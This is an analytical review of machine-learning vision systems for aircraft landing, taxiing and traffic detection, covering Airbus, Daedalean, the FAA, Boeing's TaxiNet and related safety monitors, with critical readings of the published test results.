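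Airbus has published least about taxiing. It has not described the route, the speeds, the turns or what the software did at junctions. Elboher and colleagues later used the recordings to study one part of the task, identifying what is visible from a taxiing aircraft. They trained a network to sort small pictures into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty background. It was right on 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%).

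They then used a program that either finds a small change to a picture that would alter the network's answer or proves that no such change exists. The network was much more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is partly a consequence of the test, because noise can change all 1,024 pixels independently, whereas a change in brightness shifts them all by the same amount. The proofs cover only small changes to pictures that the network already classified correctly, so they exclude the 197 it got wrong. Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product.

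### What the published record supports

The six flights, with the stated five automatic take-offs and landings each, would total thirty landings. Warwick reports in *Airbus Looks To Autonomy Applications Beyond ATTOL Project* that Airbus spread its six dedicated test flights over nine months, ending on 24 April. The six therefore probably include the December and January tests, but December's eight take-offs do not fit the figure of five per flight. If Wayfinder's network guided only the flight of 24 April, it may have guided as few as five landings.

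Airbus has not released the errors in position or touchdown point, the wind and visibility, the runways used beyond the two in January, or the number of approaches that the crew broke off. It also has not described how the pilots could take over. On Airbus airliners, a pilot can normally disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on the sidestick or moving the stick firmly, and the test crews presumably kept that option. A photo caption in AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) mentions several flights without pilot intervention. Airbus does not claim this in its closing statement, and the caption does not cover every flight.

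The flights showed that camera-based software could guide a large airliner through complete landings while its own outputs determined what the cameras saw next, which recording flights could not have shown. But without the error figures, nobody outside Airbus can tell whether the aircraft landed with a wide or narrow margin. In the same AIN article, Arne Stoschek, who ran Wayfinder, said reacting to unforeseen events was the key challenge for self-piloting. The four-metre offset in December is the only disturbance Airbus is known to have introduced on purpose, and the crew had planned it.

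### Wayfinder's flights in the United States

Wayfinder began flying its own aircraft, a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron, a month after ATTOL ended. Acubed's *Project Wayfinder Flight Test Campaign* describes a first flight on 28 July 2020 from Palo Alto to Salinas in California, with three approaches. Wayfinder used the aircraft to record images and to test each new version of the software in flight. Acubed reports no flight in which the software steered the aircraft.

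This campaign produced one of the few performance figures from Airbus's work on landing. Acubed's *The Short and the Long of It* reports that the system met accuracy requirements derived from Category III ILS, the kind used for landing in fog, more than 90% of the time on images withheld from the developers. It did slightly worse on another set and missed its overall target. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the failures were distributed, because a Kalman filter could smooth over isolated bad images but not a few approaches on which the system was wrong throughout. Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings*, a request for cooperation from airports, sets a less demanding goal of Category I accuracy, which brings an aircraft down to about 60 metres, where the pilot must see the runway to continue.

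The team later extended the network to work in the dark, when runway lights replace painted edges as the main visual features and approach light patterns differ between airports. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* lists sun flare, clouds and rain as conditions still to be addressed. This qualifies an earlier Acubed statement that the ATTOL flights had demonstrated runway detection under large variations in cloud and light.

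By the end of 2023 the Baron had visited more than 100 American airports, chosen mainly because the Airbus A320 flies there. Even so, Acubed rated the technology at readiness level 3 out of 9, a proof of concept. The software had landed an A350 three years earlier, but that demonstration at one airport had not shown that the method would work at others. Acubed also had to show regulators that the network's behavior on synthetic images predicts its behavior on real ones, which it did by comparing the two at airports it had visited.

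A larger Beechcraft, a King Air C90, joined the work in January 2025. It has seven cameras in the nose and three in the tail, about four metres above the ground, the height at which a camera might sit on an airliner like the A320. The team had found that the Baron's windscreen distorted the view of its single cockpit camera. King Air Magazine's *Pioneering the Future of Aviation Safety* reports that by 2025 the team had collected almost 23 million images from more than 1,800 approaches at nearly 200 airports. The number of approaches is a better measure of the data's variety than the number of images. Paul Smith, who directs the flights, described a system that would monitor the approach and guide the pilot, a more modest use than the automatic landings of 2020.

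*Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* (Stoschek, 2025) presents large-scale statistical testing, failure analysis and landing guidance at dusk and at night in Phoenix. The slides are labelled "example data to illustrate principle", so they show Acubed's method, not its results.

### Airbus's work on landing in Europe

Airbus took part in IMBALS, an EU research project on landing with camera images. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the system detected the runway from almost six kilometres away in clear weather and gave accurate positions over the last three kilometres. Airbus confirmed that an autopilot could use this guidance. Seren, Plyer and colleagues (2024), from ONERA and Airbus, worked on using vision to make existing automatic landing systems more robust, which is easier to justify than replacing them.

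Airbus UpNext followed ATTOL with DragonFly, which included automatic emergency landings, and Optimate, which is meant to end with an A350 test aircraft completing an automated gate-to-gate mission. It also ran Auto'Mate, an air-to-air refuelling project that used cameras, laser scanners and precise satellite positioning.

For the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, Airbus announced a demonstration of its Vision Landing Application, which analyses runway features in images from onboard cameras. Airbus intends it to give pilots or the aircraft an additional, independent source of position data, and eventually to allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment. Six years after the A350 flights, Airbus described the technology as still in research and "far from commercial certification". It has also moved the focus of development to a research organisation in Europe, but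 has not explained what this means for Acubed's flights in the United States. In 2025, Smith expected the King Air to keep flying for at least another ten years.

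## The Daedalean and FAA landing-guidance flights in Florida

Daedalean and the FAA published far more about a single day of flying than Airbus has about all of ATTOL. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which only displayed its output, on two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast and made about twenty approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the day in one chapter of their report and plot individual approaches in an appendix, including those that went wrong. The chapter and appendix differ on some points, including whether the system gave wrong guidance.

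### The aircraft, the observers and the runways

A pilot from Avidyne, an American avionics company and a partner of Daedalean, flew the Cessna with two FAA staff members aboard as observers. The camera was under the right wing. The computer sent its results to a tablet in the cabin, to Avidyne's cockpit display, and over the mobile phone network to people watching on the ground. The computer was not connected to the controls, so this was an open-loop test. A bad output could do harm only if the pilot followed it, and the pilot could see the runway through the windscreen. Balduzzi and colleagues do not report whether the pilot followed the guidance on any approach, so the flights are evidence of the output's accuracy but not of how well someone can fly by it.

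The observers checked whether the outline on the tablet fitted the runway, how far away the system detected the runway, and whether the outline jittered or disappeared. They also judged whether the deviation indicators looked reasonable and noted any concerns about how people would use the display. The chapter includes only one of their remarks, which was about the approaches at dusk.

Before the tests, Daedalean recorded more than forty approaches in the area on three two-hour flights and added them to its training data. That data included 25 approaches to one of the test runways, the most for any of them, and none to two others. A runway's number is its compass direction in tens of degrees, and L and R mark the left and right of two parallel runways.

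| Runway | Length and width | Approaches in the training data | Approaches on 31 March, according to the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4, first flight |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | None | 4, first flight |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | None | 3, second flight |
| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7, second flight |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | 1 at the end of each flight |

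The Vero Beach flights tested how well the system worked at a new airport, but Vero Beach is only about 20 kilometres from Sebastian, on the same flat coast. An unfamiliar desert runway would have been a harder test, because Daedalean's data lacked desert backgrounds.

### How the prototype differed from the design

The version that flew was still in development. Its graphics processor was slow, so the detector ran only about once every 1.4 seconds. The camera took roughly eight pictures in that time.

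Out-of-distribution detection was off because Daedalean had not finished it. This feature checks during operation whether an image resembles the data on which engineers have shown the network performs well. Without it, the second network would try to measure a runway in any crop it received, even one without a runway. The software could still withhold guidance when its estimated uncertainty was very high, but it had no working monitor to warn the crew that guidance was lost or wrong.

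Two other differences may have helped the prototype. Its pose filter had extra monitoring logic, which Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe. The prototype also used GPS to help select the runway before each landing, after which the guidance came from the camera alone. One aim of the project was to find out whether vision could replace GPS during an outage. In an outage, the pilot or another system would have to select the runway without GPS, which the flights did not test.

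The prototype also kept giving guidance down to touchdown, although it was designed to do so only until 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the runway. On a four-degree approach, the aircraft is still about 40 metres above the ground at that point. Balduzzi and colleagues did not evaluate the guidance beyond it. Daedalean had already claimed in *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (Future Transport News, 2021), a text accompanying a video of eight of the landings, that the system calculated correct data all the way to touchdown on a previously unseen runway. The FAA report contains no evaluation that would support this claim.

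### The approaches that went as planned

The first approach followed a four-degree path to Sebastian's runway 10. The system began giving guidance about 1.9 nautical miles out, close to its two-mile design limit. For most of the approach, its output stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path recorded by GPS. The Kalman filter's estimate was much less uncertain than the network's raw output.

GPS was the best reference available, but Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that it could be off by 10 metres, which limits what the comparison can show near the runway. Daedalean's display measures vertical deviation as an angle from a point one kilometre beyond the threshold. At a distance of $d$ metres before the threshold, 0.3 degrees therefore corresponds to a height difference of about

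$$\Delta h = (d + 1000)\,\tan 0.3^\circ$$

This is about 24 metres at 1.9 nautical miles and 8 metres at 0.3 nautical miles. In the last 900 metres before the runway, the assumed GPS error was larger than the 0.3-degree margin, so GPS could not confirm that the output was within it. The team later corrected the GPS heights using the altitude at touchdown, which removes a constant error but not one that changes during the approach.

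At Vero Beach, the system worked on two of the four approaches to runway 12L and, according to the chapter, on all three to 12R. This was encouraging because the second network had made much larger errors on unseen runways in recorded images. The first flight ended with an eight-degree approach to Melbourne, more than twice as steep as usual and the steepest the design allows. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system also performed well on this approach.

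### Losing the runway in hard turns

On the second and fourth approaches of the first flight, the pilot deliberately strayed from the course and turned hard to stress the system. The system lost track of the runway and found it again after a few seconds.

The cause was the slow computer. Between runs of the detector, the software used the image's rotation to estimate where the runway had moved in the picture. An ordinary turn of 3 degrees a second moves the view by 4.2 degrees in 1.4 seconds, about six times the apparent width of Sebastian's 23-metre runway from one nautical mile away. The test turns were presumably faster. A small error in the estimate can then put the runway outside the region the tracker predicts for the next detection.

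When the detector lost the runway, the system continued to give guidance for a few seconds. In the appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the Kalman filter extrapolated the aircraft's position until the detector found the runway again, so the display showed a prediction instead of a measurement. Because the filter assumes a normal descent, its predictions are least reliable in a hard turn. The published account does not give the size of the error during these gaps.

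Balduzzi and colleagues expect more powerful hardware, which they had not yet flown, to make such losses highly unlikely. That is plausible, since a detector running six times a second would face much smaller jumps. They also accept that a safety analysis must allow for a lost runway. Daedalean's less guarded text in Future Transport News describes sharp rolls meant to make the system lose the runway and concludes, "VLS won." In the flights described in the FAA report, the system did lose the runway, though it recovered.

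### Two accounts of what happened at Vero Beach

The sixth and eighth approaches of the first flight were to runway 12L, which has a parallel runway beside it. According to the chapter, the other runway came into view first, the system detected more than one runway, and it never established a track on 12L. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. The system was not designed to choose between parallel runways, and Balduzzi and colleagues write that a production version would show the pilot all the runways it found and prompt the pilot to select one.

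The appendix contains a more worrying description. On approaches 6 and 8 of what it labels flight 2, the system established a track "outside the runway" and gave wrong guidance. The chapter does not mention any such event on the second flight. Comparing the two accounts suggests that the appendix has the flights the wrong way round:

| | Chapter, flight 1 | Appendix, flight 2 | Chapter, flight 2 | Appendix, flight 1 |
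|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approaches | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Lost the runway briefly in flight | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | None mentioned | 4 |
| Failed to track the target runway | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 11, after sunset | 9 |
| Wrong distance and height | None mentioned | None mentioned | 1 | 8 and 10 |

The numbers of approaches and most of the failures match if the flights are swapped. The runway names in the appendix fit the unswapped order better, though not completely. The captions may therefore pair plots from one flight with runway names from the other.

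If the flights are swapped, Balduzzi and colleagues contradict themselves about the same approaches, reporting no guidance in the chapter and wrong guidance in the appendix. If they are not, the system gave wrong guidance on two further approaches that the chapter leaves out. Either way, the Florida flights are not reliable evidence that the system always withheld guidance when it could not find the right runway.

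The proposed remedies differ as well. In the appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues write that the current system, with out-of-distribution detection, easily recognises the situation and gives no guidance. That makes sense if the software was tracking something other than a runway, but less sense if it was tracking the parallel runway, which would produce a normal crop. In that case, the pilot would have to catch the mistake during confirmation.

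The appendix records another failure of this kind, on approach 9 of its flight 1. Several runways were in sight and the system did not establish a track on the target, but this time it detected the failure and gave no guidance.

### A wrong width and a river

On the first approach to Vero Beach's runway 12R, the system slightly underestimated its distance from the runway and its height above it, but the glide path angle stayed within the 0.3-degree corridor. The system takes its scale from the runway width in the database, and a slight error in that width, not the neural network, caused the underestimates. In the appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues describe two approaches with the same kind of error, which they also attribute to the database.

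The system displayed a wrong distance and height without warning instead of withholding guidance. In their safety assessment, Balduzzi and colleagues treat the event as wrong guidance that the crew is not told about. The observers could hardly have noticed the error by looking at the tablet, because the outline would still have fitted the runway in the picture. The comparison with GPS revealed the discrepancy. The published text does not give its size in metres or the size of the error in the stored width.

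While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a stretch of river as a runway because the two bridges crossing it resembled a runway's near and far ends. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections on these flights mostly to a lack of training data, and partly to their choice of a low confidence threshold. The detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds this threshold, so they set it low to miss fewer real runways, at the expense of more false detections.

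This was a false track rather than false landing guidance, because the aircraft was not on an approach and the design gives no guidance until the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway. The design also matches detected runways against the database, which should rule out a river far from any airfield but would not rule out a road or a taxiway beside the runway.

### Dusk

The second flight took off at 18:06 and ended an hour and three quarters later, after sunset. According to the chapter, the sun was in the camera's view and caused severe glare on the first few approaches, which would include the three to Vero Beach's runway 12R, where the system performed well. But that runway points southeast, so the evening sun should have been behind the aircraft. The chapter's only picture of glare is from the fourth approach, the first to Sebastian's runway 23, which points southwest. The good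 results at Vero Beach are therefore doubtful evidence that the system can cope with glare.

On the first approach to runway 23, the system engaged at about 1.4 nautical miles. This distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above one nautical mile on all seven approaches. At 80 knots, a plausible approach speed for a Cessna 182, guidance from 1.9 nautical miles down to 0.3 lasts about 72 seconds, while guidance that starts at one nautical mile lasts about 32. Balduzzi and colleagues judged the guidance on the last of these approaches still useful, although the runway was barely visible in the camera image.

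The FAA pilots remarked that the system did not detect the runway in the evening although they could see it. The chapter does not specify which approach they were describing. They may have meant the wait before the system engaged at Sebastian, or the final landing at Melbourne, where it never detected the runway. In both cases the system gave no guidance, and the pilots could land by eye.

The camera caused at least part of this. It had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what the pilots saw. A longer exposure would have brightened the pictures but blurred them when the aircraft moved. The training data may also have contributed, since it included only two approaches to runway 23. Balduzzi and colleagues do not separate the two causes, so it is unclear how much a better camera alone would help.

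The system is designed for use only when the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon, so the Melbourne landing was well outside its operating limits. Its failure to detect the runway there does not count against a daylight system. But the prototype had also given guidance to runway 23 during and after sunset, outside the same limit. On this flight, darkness stopped the guidance only when the detector could no longer find the runway.

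### Did the system perform well?

Balduzzi and colleagues write in their summary that the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood". They count eighteen approaches, but the appendix lists eleven for one flight and nine for the other, and the descriptions in the chapter also add up to twenty. They do not explain the difference, though leaving out the final landing of each flight would give eighteen.

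The captions in the appendix describe a fault on eight of the twenty approaches. The system briefly lost the runway on three, displayed a wrong distance and height on two, gave no guidance on one, and gave wrong guidance on two. The captions do not mention the Melbourne landing after sunset. Eight out of twenty is a lot for a system described as having "performed well", but it is not a failure rate for normal use, because the pilot provoked some of the faults on purpose and the computer was slower than the one Daedalean planned to use.

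The chapter specifies the distances over which the system should give guidance, but sets no limit on the error or the number of failures. The verdict is therefore a matter of judgement, and it is generous. Balduzzi and colleagues also write that the system performed well on the second, third and fourth approaches to Sebastian's runway 10, although it lost track of the runway on two of them.

Their claim that they understood the failures was better supported. The slow computer, the wrong width and the lack of training data are specific causes, and each suggests a remedy. The exception is the two approaches with wrong guidance, because the two accounts differ on what the system did. Wrong guidance without a warning was also the most serious failure that day, since a pilot who trusts the display has no reason to look for the mistake.

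Much of this is missing from the publicity. The company's press release, published as AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), repeats the verdict and the figure of eighteen. It lists fading daylight, steep approaches and sharp rolls as test conditions but mentions no failures. It also says the system spotted an unseen runway from "almost 5 km (3 NM)". Three nautical miles are 5.6 kilometres, so one of the two figures is off. Both are well beyond 1.9 nautical miles, the longest distance at which the chapter reports the system starting to give guidance, but detecting a runway is easier than measuring its shape well enough to guide an aircraft to it.

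Daedalean later continued its flights on an Eclipse jet, with functions for landing guidance, traffic detection and navigation without GPS. AIN (2024) reported that the team used the tablet in that aircraft mainly to record data and analyse it after the flight. A certified version would have more cameras, two in the nose and one on each wingtip, together covering 226 degrees.

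## Vision for taxiing

A taxiing aircraft moves at the speed of a car, and its vision software can usually stop it when a result is uncertain, which is impossible in the air. Stopping on a runway in use, however, is itself a hazard. The software also has far more to interpret than on an approach, including painted lines, signs, vehicles, people and other aircraft. Boeing (2025) attributes more than 10% of deaths in commercial aviation to ground operations, which include taxiing.

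Pierre Bizet, a flight operations engineer at Airbus UpNext, told Aerospace America that software has to know aircraft positions to the centimetre on the ground, whereas metres are enough to avoid collisions in flight. Finding the way is also hard at large airports such as Charles de Gaulle in Paris, which has about 200 kilometres of taxiways and runways.

### How TaxiNet steers

TaxiNet is the best-documented taxiing network. Boeing built this experimental system for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline in metres and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer network that computes both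 values directly from the image. Unlike Daedalean's landing system, it produces no outline that a person could compare with the image.

A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The simplest controller of this kind works as follows, where $\hat y$ is the estimated offset, $\hat\psi$ the estimated heading error, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the engineers choose:

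$$\delta = -(a\,\hat y + b\,\hat\psi)$$

The first term turns the aircraft towards the line. The second straightens it as it gets there, which limits overshoot. Brief random errors in the estimates do little harm because an aircraft takes seconds to change course. A constant error does more harm because the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far right, the aircraft runs 2 metres left of the line. A constant error $\varepsilon$ in the heading estimate also shifts the aircraft, by $(b/a)\,\varepsilon$. If the controller steers one degree per metre of offset and one degree per degree of heading, a constant two-degree error in the heading estimate moves the aircraft 2 metres off the line, which is more than the 1.5 metres Boeing allowed TaxiNet.

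### Four thousand simulated runs

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which TaxiNet breaks that requirement. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that varies the conditions of a simulation and records which ones cause failures. They ran closed-loop tests in the X-Plane simulator, which drew the camera images and calculated how the aircraft moved. Boeing gave the network to the team's university researchers without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be.

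Each run lasted 30 seconds. The software varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain and the starting position on the runway. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there.

Using TaxiNet, the aircraft passed 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The team then repeated the failed runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft passed every time. All the failures therefore came from the network rather than the controller.

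Some causes of failure were easy to find. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings.

The afternoon failures were harder to explain. TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest, but poorly at two or three o'clock under a clear sky. It did better at the same hour under dark clouds. When the researchers compared the images, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Restricting operation to daylight and good visibility would not have prevented any of these shadow failures.

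The team then retrained the network on new images from the simulator, using training sets of the same size as the original.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

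The amount of data was the same, so the gain came from its variety. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. Even the last version usually strayed several metres there, and it tracked the line less well than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the researchers further trained the network that had passed 82% of runs, using additional images of the crossing, and its pass rate fell to 73%. Training aimed at one weakness can evidently worsen performance elsewhere, so each new version needs the full set of tests again.

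The failure rates would probably be lower in normal operation, because few aircraft begin to taxi 8 metres off the line and 30 degrees askew. On the other hand, the retrained versions were both trained and tested in X-Plane, and might have done worse with a real camera. Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough.

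### A monitor that slows or stops the aircraft

Another DARPA programme team, led by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and tried to limit the consequences. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors around a taxiing network on a Boeing test platform. The monitors estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline without using the network. Depending on that estimate, the system lets the aircraft continue, slows it or stops it.

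There are three sources for the estimate, and the system keeps selecting the one with the highest confidence:

- The preferred source adds up the sideways velocity measured by GPS. Small velocity errors also add up, so this estimate slowly drifts.
- A conventional program finds the centreline in the camera image by looking for edges and patterns. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the drift of the GPS estimate.
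- If both fail, the system uses inertial sensors, starting from the last good position. It has to add up accelerations twice, so the error grows with the square of time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes half a metre after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20.

A fourth monitor performs out-of-distribution detection on the camera image, so that the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after a temporary slowdown or halt.

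The system has a slow command because a halt can leave the aircraft standing on a runway. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance, which is $v^2/2b$ for speed $v$ and deceleration $b$. At 10 metres per second, about 20 knots, an aircraft decelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 5 degrees away from the line, it drifts another 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres and drifts half a metre. The system therefore also predicts where the aircraft would stop, and intervenes if that point is too far off the line.

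To test the monitors, Cofer's team used deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. However, the demonstration covers only defects the team chose, and Cofer gives no rate for missed interventions or unnecessary stops.

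Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. In this case they could, but partly by relying on GPS, which vision was supposed to make less necessary. The conventional line-finding program also uses camera images, so glare or worn paint could cause both it and the network to fail at once.

### Boeing's taxi tests with a Cessna

Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California in 2025. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* dates the demonstration to May and describes the system as based on machine learning. Boeing's account does not mention TaxiNet, so the system may have used a different network.

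Engineers in a trailer typed in the controllers' instructions and sent them to the aircraft. A pilot, a flight test director and two engineers on board confirmed each instruction and then either taxied by hand or switched on the automatic system, which the pilots monitored with their hands largely off the controls. Boeing recreated the traffic of a normal airport digitally because the site was too quiet, so the tests are weak evidence that cameras can detect real vehicles and aircraft at a busy airport. Boeing was still analysing the data when it described the tests in June 2025, and it gave no figures for how closely the Caravan followed the line.

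The tests were part of a joint project with EASA on what regulators should require of such systems. According to Boeing, the design under study uses a learned component to detect and classify markings and objects, and a separate control system to operate the nosewheel, thrust and brakes under a pilot's oversight. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the planned system would also take its clearance from the controller by radio, read it back and work out the route. In the 2025 tests, the people in the trailer still listened to the controller.

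### Two networks that read airport signs

Pilots read signs beside the taxiway to learn where a centreline leads and whether they have permission to follow it. Red signs give mandatory instructions, such as where to hold before a runway, and yellow signs give information. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical sign reader they designed at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center to find out how much of the existing software standard a network could satisfy.

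The researchers considered three uses of the same network. A version that only reads signs aloud to the pilot would need development assurance level D. One that can brake the aircraft when the pilot ignores a warning would need level C, and one that guides a fully autonomous aircraft would need level B or A. The first version used a single network trained on simulator images. The researchers used 500 simulator images in all and took about 50 real ones from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test set, but that set had only about 200 images. The figure also excludes false detections, which occurred in a separate test that included images with text on other objects.

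To reach level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and made it as different from the first as they could. Established practice allows two dissimilar level D components that check each other to count together as level C. The networks differ in structure, with 19 layers in the main part of one and 50 in the other. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators, and the requirements also call for different electronic hardware. The two networks are much more separate than the four in Daedalean's landing group.

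A conventional program passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It measures the match by dividing the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The average on the test images was 0.66, and the team set the threshold at 0.32 for availability, so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. This threshold is lenient enough to accept two boxes of the same size when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team measured how often the networks agree, but a safety case would require measuring how often they agree on a wrong answer.

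The paper's standard deviation for the match values, 0.54, is also wrong, because it is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers' fitted curve implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 and a threshold that blocks roughly 2% of answers.

The comparison covers only the sign's type and position. In the earlier design, ordinary text-recognition software read the wording, so the check could miss a misread letter that sends the aircraft down the wrong taxiway. The system is also supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the listed image requirements cover only 10 to 16 metres. With the braking assumed above, an aircraft that first reads a stop sign at 16 metres can stop in time only if it is moving slower than 8 metres per second, or about 16 knots. The sign reader is a useful exercise in meeting the standard at levels D and C, but it has not steered or stopped an aircraft.

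### Airbus DragonFly

Airbus had already taxied an A350 automatically in ATTOL, but its next demonstrator, DragonFly, gave the software a more modest role on the ground. Airbus (2023) describes tests on an A350-1000 at Toulouse-Blagnac airport in which the taxi functions gave the crew audio warnings of obstacles, helped them control speed, and guided them to the runway on a special airport map. A false detection in such a system distracts the crew, but in an automatic one it could brake the aircraft.

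DragonFly also tested automatic diversion and landing in flight. When a crew member was simulated as incapacitated, the aircraft planned a diversion that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted zones, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline. Airbus published no detection rates, false alarm rates or landing errors, and did not explain which functions depended on learned vision. At the same time, it announced a new project to prepare better vision algorithms for landing and taxiing, which suggests that it considered the existing ones insufficient.

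### Optimate and the electric truck

The next demonstrator, Optimate, began on a road vehicle. Airbus (2024) put a replica of the A350 cockpit into an electric truck with cameras, GPS, inertial sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The truck could drive around an airport like an airliner. According to Airbus, using it saved money, reduced emissions and left test pilots free for deliveries and certification work. A van-sized truck that misses a turn also does much less damage than an airliner.

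At Toulouse, the truck simulated departures from a gate and taxied automatically across the airfield while in contact with the tower. FlightGlobal (2025) reports that its collision-avoidance software treated the truck as having the A350's 64.7-metre wingspan. Jonathan Rigaud, who led Optimate, found that GPS does not give an aircraft's position on the ground reliably enough, and said the team was considering quantum-based sensors as an alternative. His finding also counts against a taxi monitor that relies on GPS first, such as Cofer's.

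The truck later drove in ordinary traffic at Charles de Gaulle, where it pushed back from gates and followed controllers' instructions. By the end of those tests it had logged 250 hours, although Airbus had expected thousands. The company declined to give Aerospace America any results or its criteria for success.

A truck cannot test some aspects of taxiing an airliner. An airliner's main wheels follow far behind its nose and cut the corner in a turn, so the pilot has to steer past the centreline to keep them on the pavement. The camera's height also matters. From 2.5 metres up, a plausible height for a camera on a truck, a half-metre offset makes the centreline lean by 11 degrees in the image. That is more than twice the lean seen from 6 metres, so the offset is easier to measure from the truck.

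Airbus planned to move to an A350-1000 in late 2024, ahead of the final gate-to-gate mission. FlightGlobal reports that the A350 was tested on the ground in real traffic in March 2025 and that flights would begin in early 2026. The flights would include a simulated diversion around bad weather, which the crew could accept or reject. However, Aerospace America wrote after the Charles de Gaulle tests that it was not yet clear whether the A350 would get the automatic taxiing and anti-collision software, so the March tests may have covered only other parts of the system.

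It is unclear whether the gate-to-gate flight took place. In June 2026, Airbus still described it as the project's upcoming final step. By October the project was over, and Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, summarized it as 500 hours of testing on the tarmac. That summary is consistent with the project ending without the flight, but does not rule the flight out.

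## Detecting other aircraft by camera

In clear weather, pilots must spot other aircraft and keep out of their way, a duty known as see-and-avoid. Pilots often fail to spot other aircraft in time, which is the main argument for adding cameras and machine-learning vision. A traffic detector has to report other aircraft reliably and while there is still time to avoid a collision.

### How well pilots see other traffic

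The classic measurements of how well pilots spot other aircraft come from flight tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) reports on 24 private and commercial pilots who each flew a Beech Bonanza around a 45-minute course, believing that the study was about workload. A Cessna 421 intercepted each of them up to three times, passing 500 feet above or below. The pilots saw it on 36 of 64 passes (56%), and the median distance for those sightings was 0.99 nautical miles (1.8 kilometres). Counting all 64 passes, the Cessna had come within about 0.4 nautical miles before pilots had seen it on half of them.

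Andrews fitted a simple model to the results. A pilot's chance of seeing an aircraft in the next second is proportional to how large it looks, which depends on its visible area $A$ and the square of its distance. For an aircraft on a collision course with closing speed $v$, in perfectly clear air, the chance of having seen it by the time $t$ seconds remain is

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\beta A}{v^2\,t}\right)$$

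The constant $\beta$ measures how effectively the pilot searches. With the value of $\beta$ from these flights and an allowance for haze, the model gives a pilot a 9% to 19% chance of having seen a light aircraft 24 seconds before collision at a closing speed of 240 knots. At 12 seconds, the chance is only 27% to 40%.

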